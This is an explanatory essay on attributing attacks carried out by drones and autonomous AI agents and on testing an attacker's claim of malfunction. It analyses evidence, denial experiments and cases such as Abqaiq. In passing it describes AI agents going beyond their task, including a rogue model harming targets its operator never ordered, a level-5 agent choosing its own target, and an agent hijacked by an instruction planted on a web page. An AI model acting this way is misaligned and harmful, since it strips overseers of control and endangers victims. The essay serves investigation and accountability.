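# Attributing attacks by autonomous systems and testing the attacker's denial

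## What must be shown when a machine carried out the attack

Attribution means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, who is behind an attack. This work changes when an autonomous system did the damage. An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses some of its own actions. Examples include AI programs that break into computer networks and some armed drones.

Suppose a drone crosses a border at night and hits a fuel terminal in a port. The next morning the neighbouring state says that the drone belonged to its navy and that the crew lost control of it during an exercise, and promises to pay for the damage. The port's government thinks the strike was deliberate. Both sides agree on whose drone it was and what it hit, but not on whether anyone meant it to happen, and the wreckage may hold little evidence either way.

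If the strike was deliberate, the neighbour is relying on deniability, which is the ability to disown an attack without anyone showing that the denial is a lie. Deniability is plausible if a reasonable outsider could believe the denial, and implausible if few people do. Governments sometimes have reasons to issue a denial that hardly anyone believes, but the investigator only has to find out whether the denial is true.

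### Machine, operator, sponsor, intent

The investigator has four questions to answer. Which machine or AI model acted? Who was the operator, the person or organisation that launched the drone or ran the program? Was there a sponsor, a state or group on whose behalf the operator acted? And did the operator or the sponsor intend the harm? (Lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly, for the rules on when someone's conduct counts as a state's own.)

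Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay on hacking by people, separates the machine, the human intruder and the party ultimately responsible, and uses an invented case to show how they can differ. An intruder in Greece takes over an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to break into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained of problems with some activity at a facility in San Francisco. Neither man mentioned hacking. Technical tracing might lead as far as the keyboard in Greece, but identifying the person using it takes other evidence, such as a question he once posted in a private forum. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case that Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is responsible,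 and that choosing among them is partly a political judgement.

In Lin's account, investigators first work out whether foul play caused a computer to misbehave, and attribution proper starts once they think it did. Often they presume malice because such damage rarely happens by accident. That presumption is weaker for an autonomous system. A drone can pick out a building and fly into it, which looks deliberate, even though nobody wanted that building hit. So after finding the operator, the investigator has to consider intent again, this time by establishing what the operator asked for and expected.

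Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, make the same division for AI programs. The same harmful act may come from a malicious operator, a benign operator who specified the goal badly, or a benign operator whose program followed an instruction planted on a web page. They add that the division concerns only intent, so a benign operator may still bear responsibility for what happened.

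### An answer to one question does not settle the next

In the port case, a serial number may prove that the navy bought the drone, but not that a naval crew launched it that night. Proof that the crew launched it would not show that the government ordered the flight, and proof that the government ordered the flight would not show that it ordered the strike. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where the police cannot tell from the registration who was driving.

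*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) builds this independence into its notation. It writes attribution of a state's AI-run cyber operation as a list of three separate findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. No finding follows from another, so a single statement of confidence can hide a weak one. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each of the four answers (this machine, this operator, this sponsor, on purpose), given the ones before it, then confidence in the full accusation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

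The answer to one of these questions can still help answer the others. Lin points out that if an intrusion started on a machine in a country where few people have access to computers, the list of suspects is short. Investigators can also reason in the other direction, from the sponsor to the machine. An intercepted conversation between ministers might identify the sponsor of the port strike before anyone has recovered a piece of the drone.

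Not every decision needs all four answers. To stop an ongoing attack, a defender mainly needs to find the machine. A prosecutor needs a person, and a government considering retaliation needs the sponsor and some view of intent. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the US think tank RAND, describes a crisis exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

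### Five denials

An accused party can contest any of the four answers, and the common denials differ mainly in how much they leave uncontested.

| Denial | What the accused accepts | What the accused disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Not ours | Only that an attack took place | The machine, and with it everything else |
| Stolen or hijacked | That the machine was once theirs | Who operated it at the time |
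| Malfunctioned | That they owned it and launched it | Intent |
| Acted without orders | The machine, and usually the operator | Sponsorship, if a person disobeyed; intent, if an AI model went beyond its task |
| A proxy acted alone | Sometimes, that they know or arm the group | Sponsorship |

A proxy is a group that fights or hacks for a state without belonging to its forces. Any of the five denials can be true. For example, "not ours" is true when the attack was a false flag, made to look like someone else's.

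"Acted without orders" can describe two different situations. In the older one, a person disobeyed. Lin imagines a warship from a made-up country, Elbonia, that fires a missile at an American ship, after which Elbonia's government calls the captain a rogue. Lin puts the burden of proof on Elbonia, because states generally answer for their armed forces, and lists what it might do to meet that burden. It could prosecute the captain, apologise, pay reparations, let American investigators interview the crew, or hand over the captain's orders, the ship's message traffic and the recordings from the bridge. The orders and message traffic, provided they are genuine and complete, are better evidence than an apology or reparations, because they bear directly on who decided what, while a guilty government could also apologise and pay.

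The newer story is about a rogue model, an AI model that does serious harm its operator neither ordered nor wanted. The term does not imply malice. There is no captain to put on trial or interview. The nearest equivalents to his orders are the instructions the operator gave the model and the log of what the model did next.

### Degrees of autonomy

How believable that story is depends on how much the machine had to decide. At the low end, a pilot steers a drone by radio all the way to the target. A drone that flies preset waypoints needs no pilot, but it decides nothing about the target, because somebody chose every coordinate before launch. Autonomous weapons decide more. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) defines them as weapons that, once activated, find, select and strike targets without human intervention,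 by matching sensor data against a stored target profile. The people who launch such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

Many of the drones used in recorded attacks were only partly autonomous, and a large number of drones striking together is weak evidence of autonomy. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, notes that each of the roughly 100 drones Ukraine sent against Russian airbases in June 2025 reportedly had its own pilot.

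AI agents are at the top of the range. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or command line, to pursue a task over many steps. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent takes in information, works out a step, carries it out through a tool, and reads the result before choosing the next one. A person may set the goal and then leave the agent to work alone.

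*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) offers a scale for how much that person decided before leaving. For example, in a cyberattack on the port's fuel terminal, a level 1 instruction specifies the computer to attack, the method and each step. A level 2 instruction specifies the computer and a general type of method, and the agent picks the technique. A level 3 instruction specifies only the computer. A level 4 instruction specifies the terminal, and the agent chooses which of its computers to attack and how. A level 5 instruction gives an objective, such as cutting the region's fuel exports, and the agent chooses everything else, including whether to attack this port at all.

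The scale measures the instruction, so the same agent can run at level 1 in one operation and level 5 in the next. It doesn't cover what happens during the run. An operator who gives a level 5 instruction but approves each step has made a series of decisions, and may find it harder to claim that the result surprised them than an operator who gave a level 3 instruction and left the agent unsupervised.

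Saito and colleagues use the scale to explain why agents differ from older weapons that work unattended. Someone who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, but has already fixed the rule that whoever does gets hurt. A self-spreading computer worm likewise follows rules that its author wrote. A level 5 agent works out the rule after the person has gone. Unlike someone who laid a mine, its operator can say that the machine chose the target, in this case the port, and might be telling the truth. Most autonomous weapons are closer to the mine in this respect, because somebody wrote the target profile.

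### What autonomy removes from the evidence, and what it leaves

Three kinds of evidence become scarcer as machines take over more of the work. One is the radio link between a remotely piloted drone and its pilot, whose signals a listener may be able to record or trace to their source. A drone that needs no instructions in flight can operate with its communications jammed or switched off. This evidence is lost even at low levels of autonomy, since a simple waypoint drone can fly without a pilot's signal.

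A person's working habits can also help identify an attacker. Lin mentions the language setting of a keyboard and the timing of keystrokes, which can be distinctive enough to single out one typist. An agent that writes and runs its own commands leaves fewer such marks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Russian and Chinese hackers using the same AI to write an attack script, which makes the script less useful for telling them apart. An attacker could also direct an AI to imitate another group's style as a false flag.

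The last thing that must be shown is an order that matches each act. Malik and colleagues stress the gap in time between authorising an autonomous system and the harm it does, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of the particular act. Gruber and Hilgert found the same difficulty in their technical study of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine. They propose sorting each of an agent's actions into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or its origin cannot be determined. Rerunning the agent does not reliably resolve the doubtful cases, because it can respond differently to the same request. When they gave OpenClaw the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file.

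Much other evidence survives. A drone still has an airframe, electronics and software that somebody made and somebody bought. An AI agent still needs computers to run on, accounts to act through and usually money to pay for both. Lohn expects the motive, the ownership and location of the attack infrastructure, and leaders' communications to remain as clues even if an AI conducts the entire attack. Chocron and colleagues write that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans". In their view, the problem is that different parties hold different parts of the evidence. The victim sees the attack, while the model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it, sees which account was using the model. The provider's records do not exist if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider.

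Autonomy can also create evidence that a human attacker would never leave. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw's disk and found transcripts of the user's messages, the model's stated reasoning and every tool it used. A human hacker writes down nothing comparable to that reasoning, although it is only a partial guide because it does not always reflect what drove a choice. Lohn suggests that investigators who capture an attacking agent might be able to question it about its purpose, though its answers would reveal little about the aims of the humans behind it if they could update it remotely. Access is a larger obstacle because the most useful log is often on the accused party's machine. Bo and colleagues observe that outside investigators generally depend on a state's willingness to share what it has.

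Experts disagree about whether this makes intent easier or harder to prove, and Bo and colleagues report both opinions. Some experts think it is harder because investigators have to trace the harm back through complicated code. Others think it is easier because programming a weapon to strike when certain conditions are met records the user's intention, which makes the link between decision and result clearer. Each view is probably right about a different part of the range. If investigators recover a level 1 instruction, or a waypoint file that ends at the fuel terminal, they have something close to a signed order, and anyone who claims a malfunction has to explain why the terminal's coordinates were in the file. A level 5 instruction that never mentions the port proves much less, so the investigator also has to ask what the operator knew about how the agent was likely to behave.

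## What an attacker gains from a denial, and whether autonomy adds to it

The neighbour can gain from denying that the strike on the port's fuel terminal was deliberate, even if the port's government is certain that it was. Political scientists have identified these gains mostly by studying covert action, meaning operations abroad that the sponsoring state does not admit to. People carried out the attacks in nearly all of their cases, so the cases provide a baseline for judging what autonomy adds.

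### What a denial is for

A denial can be useful even when few people believe it. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) distinguish whether outsiders can see a state's role from whether the state acknowledges it, two questions that earlier writers on covert action had merged. British officials made a similar distinction in the 1960s, when Britain was fighting secret wars in Yemen and Indonesia. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if there was some evidence but ministers could still deny Britain's part in Parliament or at the United Nations. Cormac and Aldrich argue that many well-known covert actions, such as the American arming of Afghan fighters in the 1980s, were open secrets. They recognise that their cases lean towards open secrets because operations that stayed secret are missing from the record.

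An attacker can use such a denial to gain time. The victim has to establish the facts while the two sides dispute them, and the damage may be done before it can investigate or retaliate. Alliances are slower still because their members have to agree. Cormac and Aldrich argue that unacknowledged operations let Russia test how NATO responds and raise doubts about Article 5, the clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. An ally that wants to avoid a confrontation can cite the denial as its reason, which may partly explain why European governments have been reluctant to blame Russia for drone sightings.

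Sometimes the victim wants the denial too. The political scientist Austin Carson argues this in *Secret Wars* (2018), the subject of H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war against American-led forces. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government kept quiet. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. In his account, publicity would have helped American hawks demand a wider war, and Moscow also signalled that it meant to stay within limits by hiding its part. Carson calls this collusion, though a review in Lawfare points out that the term mostly refers to tacit cooperation.

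Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in the book, which come from the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. John Schuessler, a reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, sees a tension between two of its assumptions, that a large war would be so ruinous that every major power wants to avoid it, and that it is hard enough to avoid that they hide their actions from the public. If the ruin were that obvious, hawks should have less influence. The cases also concern foreign forces fighting in someone else's war. A government whose own port is burning finds it harder to keep quiet, although it might still welcome an excuse not to retaliate.

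A denial can also be aimed at an audience at home. Unnamed American officials planted press stories about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen. According to Cormac and Aldrich, these stories built public support while the government still did not officially acknowledge the programme. A leader may also want to deny knowing about an attack and blame a "rogue elephant", an official who supposedly acted alone. This is separate from the state's denial that it carried out the attack. Wreckage or a prisoner can show that the state was responsible, but showing that the leader knew usually takes a document or a witness to the order.

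Brown and Fazal (2021) observe in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of hacking typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial" (a statement that sounds like a denial without being one) rather than deny the accusation outright. They argue that this keeps a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state was involved. A state may want to remain a suspect because suspicion can frighten rivals. Cormac and Aldrich give the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor, which could deter Iran only if Iran did not believe Israel's denials.

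### Experiments on denials that contradict the evidence

Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, ran three survey experiments in the United States to test whether a denial still works when the evidence contradicts it. Participants read a fictional news report about an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the main experiment, with 954 people, the report said independent observers thought the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Some participants then read that Iran claimed responsibility, and the others that Iran denied any involvement. Everyone rated public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war as possible responses. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, the denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent.

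The second experiment (477 people) replaced Iran with Qatar. The third (492 people) used Iran again and added eyewitnesses, satellite images and evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. Bloch and McManus conclude that even an unconvincing denial reduces the demand for escalation. It did so most consistently by making people less certain who was responsible and less worried that holding back would damage their country's reputation. It also made them feel less insulted.

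These experiments compared a denial with an open claim of responsibility, but a government that attacks in secret is more likely to be choosing between a denial and silence. Bloch and McManus expect silence to have a calming effect too, though a smaller one, so the 14 points probably overstate what a denial would add. An earlier experiment, by Pischedda and Cheon, found no significant effect. It described an explosion at a NATO base, and American support for an airstrike or war was about the same whether Russia claimed responsibility or denied it. The results may differ because Russia is a major power, which people may be unwilling to fight whatever it says.

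### The case that autonomy helps

The Soviet airmen in Korea show how a crew can reveal who sent it. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that they wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and were told to speak Korean over the radio. They also had to stay away from territory held by United Nations forces, where a crash would have exposed them. The Americans soon heard them speaking Russian anyway. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to overhear or capture, so its owner could send it over enemy territory at less risk of exposure, though the wreckage might still identify the owner.

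Machines can also reduce the number of people who know about an attack. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* describes secrecy as difficult to maintain, and more so as an operation grows. Suppose that each person who knows about an operation has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 63 per cent. If ten people know, it is about 10 per cent. Replacing 100 pilots with ten planners could therefore make a large attack much less likely to leak. The reduction in risk is smaller if many engineers and technicians also know what the machines are for.

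Attackers also benefit because software is easy to copy. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) recall that a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency, which then spread rapidly among other attackers. A leaked military AI agent could spread in the same way, and they think that someone with only the model's parameters could reconstruct it. After such a leak, finding a state's agent in a victim's network would not show that the state had launched it. A state could also give copies to a proxy, but Dubber and Lazar warn governments against doing this for deniability, since a proxy may lack the discipline to control the agent.

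A leader who blames an attack on a rogue official has to worry that the official will reveal the leader's involvement, even if it was only a private hint. An AI agent with a broad objective can choose a target, such as a port, without any hint, so a witness may have nothing to reveal.

Finally, autonomous systems do go wrong, and people are readier to believe an excuse if they know such things happen. In *Cryptographic Deniability*, a study of disputed messages, participants were much more likely to believe a denial if they had access to a tool for forging screenshots, or had merely heard that one existed. Public warnings about rogue AI could have a similar effect. Dubber and Lazar, for example, expect competition to push states into fielding cyber agents before fully testing them, which makes a real loss of control more likely and a false claim of one easier to believe.

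An attacker can prepare for such a claim in advance. Joseph and Malis (2026) use a mathematical model to study cover stories. In the model, a government can reach its goal openly or by a secret method that its audience would object to and might not detect. The audience sees the outcome and has to judge which method produced it. In the port case, the naval exercise could be the cover story, because it gives the drone an innocent reason to be in the air that night.

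### The case that it does not

Besides hearing voices on the radio, the Americans in Korea knew, according to Weathersby, that China had no trained fighter pilots of its own. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes a similar method for hacking, in which investigators ask, before any forensic work, which states have both the capacity and the incentive to delegate such an attack. Cheap AI agents make capacity a weaker clue because more states and groups could have carried out the attack, but the agents do not change who benefits from it. If only one government had a reason to burn the port's fuel that week, the absence of a pilot does little to clear that government.

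Victims also act without proof. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue that an attack makes people angry, and angry people want someone to blame and become confident about who did it on limited evidence. Their experiment, which described a terrorist attack, gave the argument some support. Governments may be calmer than the public, but they don't need proof that would satisfy a court before they expel diplomats or impose sanctions. This willingness to act without proof limits what a guilty state gains from a denial, but it doesn't make attribution more accurate, because anger can just as easily fall on the wrong country.

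A record of accidents helps the accused less if accidents rarely hit targets as valuable as the one that was hit. Suppose a neighbour sends 200 drones across the border on purpose and another 2,000 stray across by mistake. If half of the deliberate flights but only one in 200 strays hit something as valuable as a fuel terminal, then 100 deliberate flights and ten strays hit such a target. A hit on the terminal is therefore ten times as likely to be deliberate as accidental, even though most drones that cross the border are strays. An investigator should ask how often accidents hit similar targets, as well as how often accidents happen. This argument is weaker for systems that choose their own targets. An AI agent pursuing a broad objective may seek out valuable computers, so the harm it does without orders can look like a planned attack.

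Claiming a loss of control also has drawbacks. The claimant admits that it deploys weapons it cannot control, which may alarm its allies and its own public. The claim also gives the victim a basis for demanding the logs, access to the engineers and the grounding of similar drones. An honest government has reasons to refuse some of this, such as protecting military secrets, but refusing everything makes the excuse look worse. The drawbacks are greater for an AI agent that can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar think that removing such an agent might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications, so a state that said it had released one by accident would have to answer to many more countries than the original victim.

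A claim of malfunction is also only a partial denial, since the state admits that the machine was its own. Bloch and McManus tested only total denials, and they expect partial ones to calm the public less because they often imply responsibility. But their theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. They argue that people feel challenged or insulted when they think an act was meant that way, and a claim of malfunction denies that intent. Which effect is larger for a runaway machine is an open question.

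Some attackers would defeat their own purpose if the attack convincingly passed for an accident. A state that strikes a port to force a concession needs the port's government to understand who did it and why. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s partly to send such a message, but Cormac and Aldrich report that communication within the Indonesian army was too poor for it to have the intended effect. If the port's government believes the drone malfunctioned, it will ask for compensation and have no reason to make concessions. Autonomy is therefore more useful to a saboteur who only wants the fuel destroyed than to a state trying to coerce its neighbour.

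### What would have to be true

There is little direct evidence on whether autonomy makes a denial more believable. The closest comparison comes from experiments on human proxies, who also stand between a sponsor and an attack. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, asked Americans in three surveys about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, people blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less inclined to demand sanctions on its senior leaders. Their attitudes towards more forceful US responses did not change.

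An autonomous machine could shift less blame away from a state than a proxy militia does, because a militia, unlike a machine, may have its own reasons to attack. It could also shift more, because it can't be interrogated about who sent it. A direct test would describe the same attack to all participants but vary whether the attacking craft had a crew and whether the accused state said "not ours" or "we lost control of it".

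Autonomy would make attacks easier to deny only if investigators relied heavily on people, such as captured pilots and officials who talk, to trace attacks to their sponsors. If they rely mostly on hardware, payments and accounts, removing the crew hinders them less. A claim of accident would be credible only if earlier accidents had hit similar targets at similarly convenient times, and if outsiders did not hold it against the accused for withholding its logs. The attacker would also have to choose its story early, because a state that switches from "not ours" to "it malfunctioned" after investigators find a serial number has shown that its first statement was false.

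The opposite case holds only if the list of plausible sponsors stays short even as capable agents become cheap, and if audiences hold owners responsible for what their machines do, or at least treat a refusal to allow inspection as a sign of guilt. These conditions are easier to imagine for a large armed drone launched near a tense border than for an AI agent that thousands of people could have downloaded. Even with the drone, a victim's government that wants to avoid a confrontation may accept a story about a malfunction that it does not believe, much as the United States kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea.

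## Identifying a drone from its wreckage, electronics and route

Investigators can sometimes trace a drone's wreckage to a factory, a buyer or a launch site. They begin at the crash site, where evidence disappears fastest, and then examine the airframe, components, memory and route.

### From the crash site to the maker

In the port case, firefighters reach the burning fuel terminal first, and they may move or wash away pieces of the drone before anyone photographs them. Once bomb-disposal officers have checked for an unexploded warhead, investigators photograph each fragment where it lies, record its position, seal it in a numbered bag and note everyone who handles it afterwards. This record, called the chain of custody, makes it harder for the neighbour to claim later that somebody planted or swapped a part, though it does not identify the attacker. The positions of the fragments and the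 angle of the hole in a tank wall can show the direction of the drone's final approach.

Investigators identify the airframe by measuring the wings and fuselage, noting the materials and engine mounting, and comparing these with drones that others have examined or that armed forces have displayed. A match gives the type and often the designer. It is weaker evidence of who built this particular drone, because governments sell and give away designs, and rivals copy them.

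Components can narrow the list of suspects. An engine or circuit board may carry a serial number that its manufacturer can match to a sale, and investigators then ask each buyer in turn where the part went. A part's date code shows the earliest date the drone could have been assembled. The country where a part was made is much less informative. *Flight Performance Analysis of the Samad Attack Drones* (Voskuijl, Dekkers and Savelsberg, 2020) notes that the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, fly Samad attack drones with German or Chinese engines.

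The Washington Institute, a US think tank, lists middlemen in Hong Kong, Bangkok, Athens, Tehran, Muscat and Abu Dhabi who helped supply the Houthis. Tracing parts through such middlemen can reveal who buys them for the operator. The trail ends early if a part is an unlicensed copy, because the original manufacturer never sold it. It may also end at a web shop, since one Chinese drone engine was on sale online for $29,000.

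### Memory and route

The flight controller, the small computer that steers the drone, may be the most informative part if it survives. Technicians copy its memory before they switch anything on, because starting the board can overwrite data. They also compute a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the data later. The memory may hold the launch position, the planned waypoints and a log of the drone's position over time. A SIM card or satellite modem can lead to an account, though the account holder may be fictitious or a victim of theft.

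Many attack drones store little data or encrypt what they store, and an attacker can load a false launch position before take-off. Investigators therefore check the stored route against evidence that is harder to fake, such as radar recordings and the fuel left in the tank.

The curve of the Earth hides distant low-flying objects from radar. An antenna 20 metres above the sea can detect an aircraft at 3,000 metres from about 240 km away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 60 km. A low-flying drone's radar track may therefore begin long after its launch. Investigators can try to extend the track backwards with recordings of the drone's radio signals, records of its SIM card connecting to mobile-phone masts, and data on which ships were nearby.

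Investigators can use a reconstructed route to establish the launch point, but they can identify the operator from it only if they know who controlled that place at the time. In the port case, a track starting at a naval vessel would come close to identifying the operator, while one starting in a forest near the border would leave many suspects.

### Abqaiq: a claim of responsibility that did not fit the weapons

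On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil-processing plant and the Khurais oil field in eastern Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *Houthis Strike Saudi Oil Infrastructure* cites Saudi officials as saying that the attack disrupted half of the country's oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility and said they had used ten drones. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. The Houthis' claim supported Iran's denial, so investigators had to test both.

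The confession did not match the debris well. Voskuijl and colleagues count at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. Binnie reported in *Saudi military presents evidence of Iranian involvement in oil facility attacks* that the Saudi military displayed wreckage four days after the attack, including missiles that had crashed before reaching Abqaiq. An independent inspection was valuable because Saudi Arabia was the victim, an accuser and the keeper of the evidence. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020), which monitors the arms embargo on the Houthis for the Security Council, carried one out.

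The panel examined the remains of a delta-wing drone with a wingspan of 215 centimetres and a rotary engine at the back. Its carbon-fibre structure was much better made than those of the Houthis' other drones, and Houthi media had never shown the type. The cruise missiles largely matched the Quds-1, which the Houthis had displayed as their own. Judging by the workmanship, the panel did not believe the Quds-1 was developed or built in Yemen. Its engine was an unlicensed copy of the TJ-100, a small Czech jet engine. Markings on the engines showed they were made in 2019, and the missile first appeared in attacks that June, so the panel concluded that the Houthis had received the missiles in breach of the embargo.

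The engines were labelled "Model T10S", which the Washington Institute suggests is shorthand for Tolou-10, the name under which Iran reportedly showed its own copy of the TJ-100 in 2016. Stronger evidence came from a small vessel that a US warship stopped in the Arabian Sea in November 2019. It was carrying a dismantled Quds-1 with a label in Farsi, which recorded that the missile had passed a test at an Iranian facility that February. However, the custody record had a gap. The panel had asked for the coordinates of the seizure, the vessel's GPS and satellite-phone data, and interviews with the crew, but was still waiting for a reply when it reported.

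These parts are good evidence that Iran made the missiles, but they do not show where the attackers launched them, so the panel examined range and direction.

The simplest estimate of a drone's range is its cruising speed multiplied by how long its fuel lasts. Voskuijl and colleagues used a fuller model, based on photographs and UN measurements, to estimate the range of a different Houthi drone, the Samad-3. It carries about 47 litres of fuel, burns at most 6.5 litres an hour, and cruises at roughly 120 km/h. At the maximum burn rate, the fuel would last a little over seven hours, enough for nearly 900 km. But a cruising drone uses much less than full power and so burns fuel more slowly, and the fuller model gave a range of more than 1,800 km.

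| Weapon | Estimated maximum range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-wing drone, in the debris | 540–900 km | UN panel |
| Delta-wing drone, in the debris | 180–300 km | Washington Institute |
| Quds-1 cruise missile, in the debris | 700–800 km | UN panel |
| Samad-3, another Houthi drone | More than 1,800 km | Voskuijl and colleagues |

The panel concluded that neither weapon in the debris could have reached the targets from Houthi territory, which it put about 1,200 km from Abqaiq and 1,000 km from Khurais. This conclusion depends on the panel having identified the weapons correctly, because the Houthis already had a drone that could strike at such distances, the Samad-3. The panel had examined the remains of one after an attack in August 2019 on the Shaybah oil field, more than 1,000 km from Houthi territory. If the Abqaiq debris had come from Samad-3s, the attack could still have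 been launched from Yemen. Voskuijl and colleagues still considered the exact types of drone unclear, and they could not model the delta-wing design because too little information about it was public.

The margin is also narrower than the panel's distances suggest. The Washington Institute thinks the true distances are closer to 1,000 and 900 km, which would put Abqaiq only 100 km beyond the panel's highest range estimate for the delta-wing drone. The Institute's own, lower range estimate would widen the gap again, but it appears to assume that the engine runs at full power throughout, which would make the estimate too low.

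The weapons' direction of approach helps to make up for this uncertainty. The panel found that they approached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east, although Yemen lies to the south. A drone that follows waypoints can circle round its target, so direction alone would be weak evidence. But a detour uses fuel, and weapons that could barely reach Abqaiq from Yemen in a straight line could hardly have flown past it and turned back.

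The northern approach does not by itself show that the drones were launched from Iran either. The panel accepted that the attackers might have launched them from a ship, an aircraft or inside Saudi Arabia. The Washington Institute notes that drones launched from Iran's coast or from the Gulf would have had to turn south-east near the end of the flight.

The panel also doubted that the Houthis could carry out such a precise and complex attack. This is its weakest reason, because outside training could have improved their abilities.

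The panel stated its conclusion with varying confidence. In one passage, it doubts that the weapons had the range. In another, which USIP's *U.N. Report* quotes, it finds the Houthis "unlikely to be responsible". In a third, which Voskuijl and colleagues quote, it states flatly that Houthi forces did not launch the attacks. The panel did not blame anyone else.

Identifying a weapon's maker does not establish who launched it. The panel thought that some other attacks with the same types of weapon had come from Yemen, so two missiles from the same Iranian production line could have had different launch sites and operators. The published wreckage from Abqaiq supports a finding about the maker and counts strongly against a launch from Yemen. Showing that Iran itself carried out the attack would require further evidence, such as intercepted communications or radar tracks that reach back to the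 launch.

### When the wreckage is not enough

Investigators of the Abqaiq attack had about 25 weapons to examine, some of which had fallen short of the target. In Estonia, a single drone hit the Auvere power plant at 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026 and exploded against a chimney. Prosecutors closed the case in October. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that the collision and explosion had destroyed so much of the drone that prosecutors could not reliably establish its origin from the surviving parts.

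The investigators suspected that the drone was Ukrainian and had strayed off course. They consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned an examination, but could not confirm this. The circumstances fit their theory. Ukraine attacked targets in Russia in three waves that night, and several other drones entered Estonian airspace, according to InternetUA's *В Естонії завершили розслідування щодо дрона, який врізався в димар електростанції* (2026). Estonia's security service found no sign of deliberate action against the country. The investigators thus reached a tentative view on intent without identifying the drone.

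The more drones an attacker sends, the more likely investigators are to identify at least one. Suppose that each drone independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a part that identifies it. Investigators then have a 10 per cent chance of identifying a single drone, and about a 93 per cent chance of identifying at least one of 25. An attacker who wants to stay anonymous therefore has a reason to send only one or two, even though they would do less damage.

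Investigators may not find a culprit even when they have plenty of wreckage. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about two dozen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and the farthest debris turned up almost 300 km from the eastern border. Prosecutors in Lublin closed their investigation because they could not identify the person responsible, according to h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026). Some of the drones contained Polish SIM cards, but the authorities have not disclosed whether they were stolen or bought illegally. Most of the file is secret, including the reasons for closing the case, so outsiders cannot judge how far the SIM cards led. The prosecutors needed a person to charge, so their failure to find one does not cast doubt on the drones' Russian origin.

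### Testing the claim that the drone was a copy

An accused state can accept that the wreckage looks like its own drone but say that somebody else built a copy. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, its military command said that the two countries had copied the Shahed-136, an Iranian delta-wing attack drone, and were using the copy, "Lucas", to strike Iran's neighbours and frame Tehran. The command said that others had falsely blamed Iran for attacks in places including Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq, and that Iran accepts responsibility for its strikes in official statements (The Express Tribune, *Iran alerts region to US-Israel 'deceptive, satanic' drone plot to frame Tehran*, 2026).

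Part of this is true, since LUCAS is a US attack drone modelled on the Shahed-136. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, rejected the rest. It said that US attack drones were hitting only Iranian military capabilities, and that Iran had launched thousands of drones and missiles at its neighbours. Phillips writes in *CENTCOM*, a news report on the exchange, that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the same accusation against the US in an interview but gave no evidence.

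People who saw the drone at night or in a blurred video might not be able to tell a LUCAS from a Shahed-136, because the two have nearly the same outline. Investigators can tell them apart from wreckage. LUCAS is smaller and much lighter, so the wingspan, engine size and warhead remains should all differ. Investigators could also compare the circuit-board layouts, serial-number styles, software and communications equipment with confirmed examples of each type. An American microchip would not show that the drone was a LUCAS, because investigators have found many American microchips in Shaheds.

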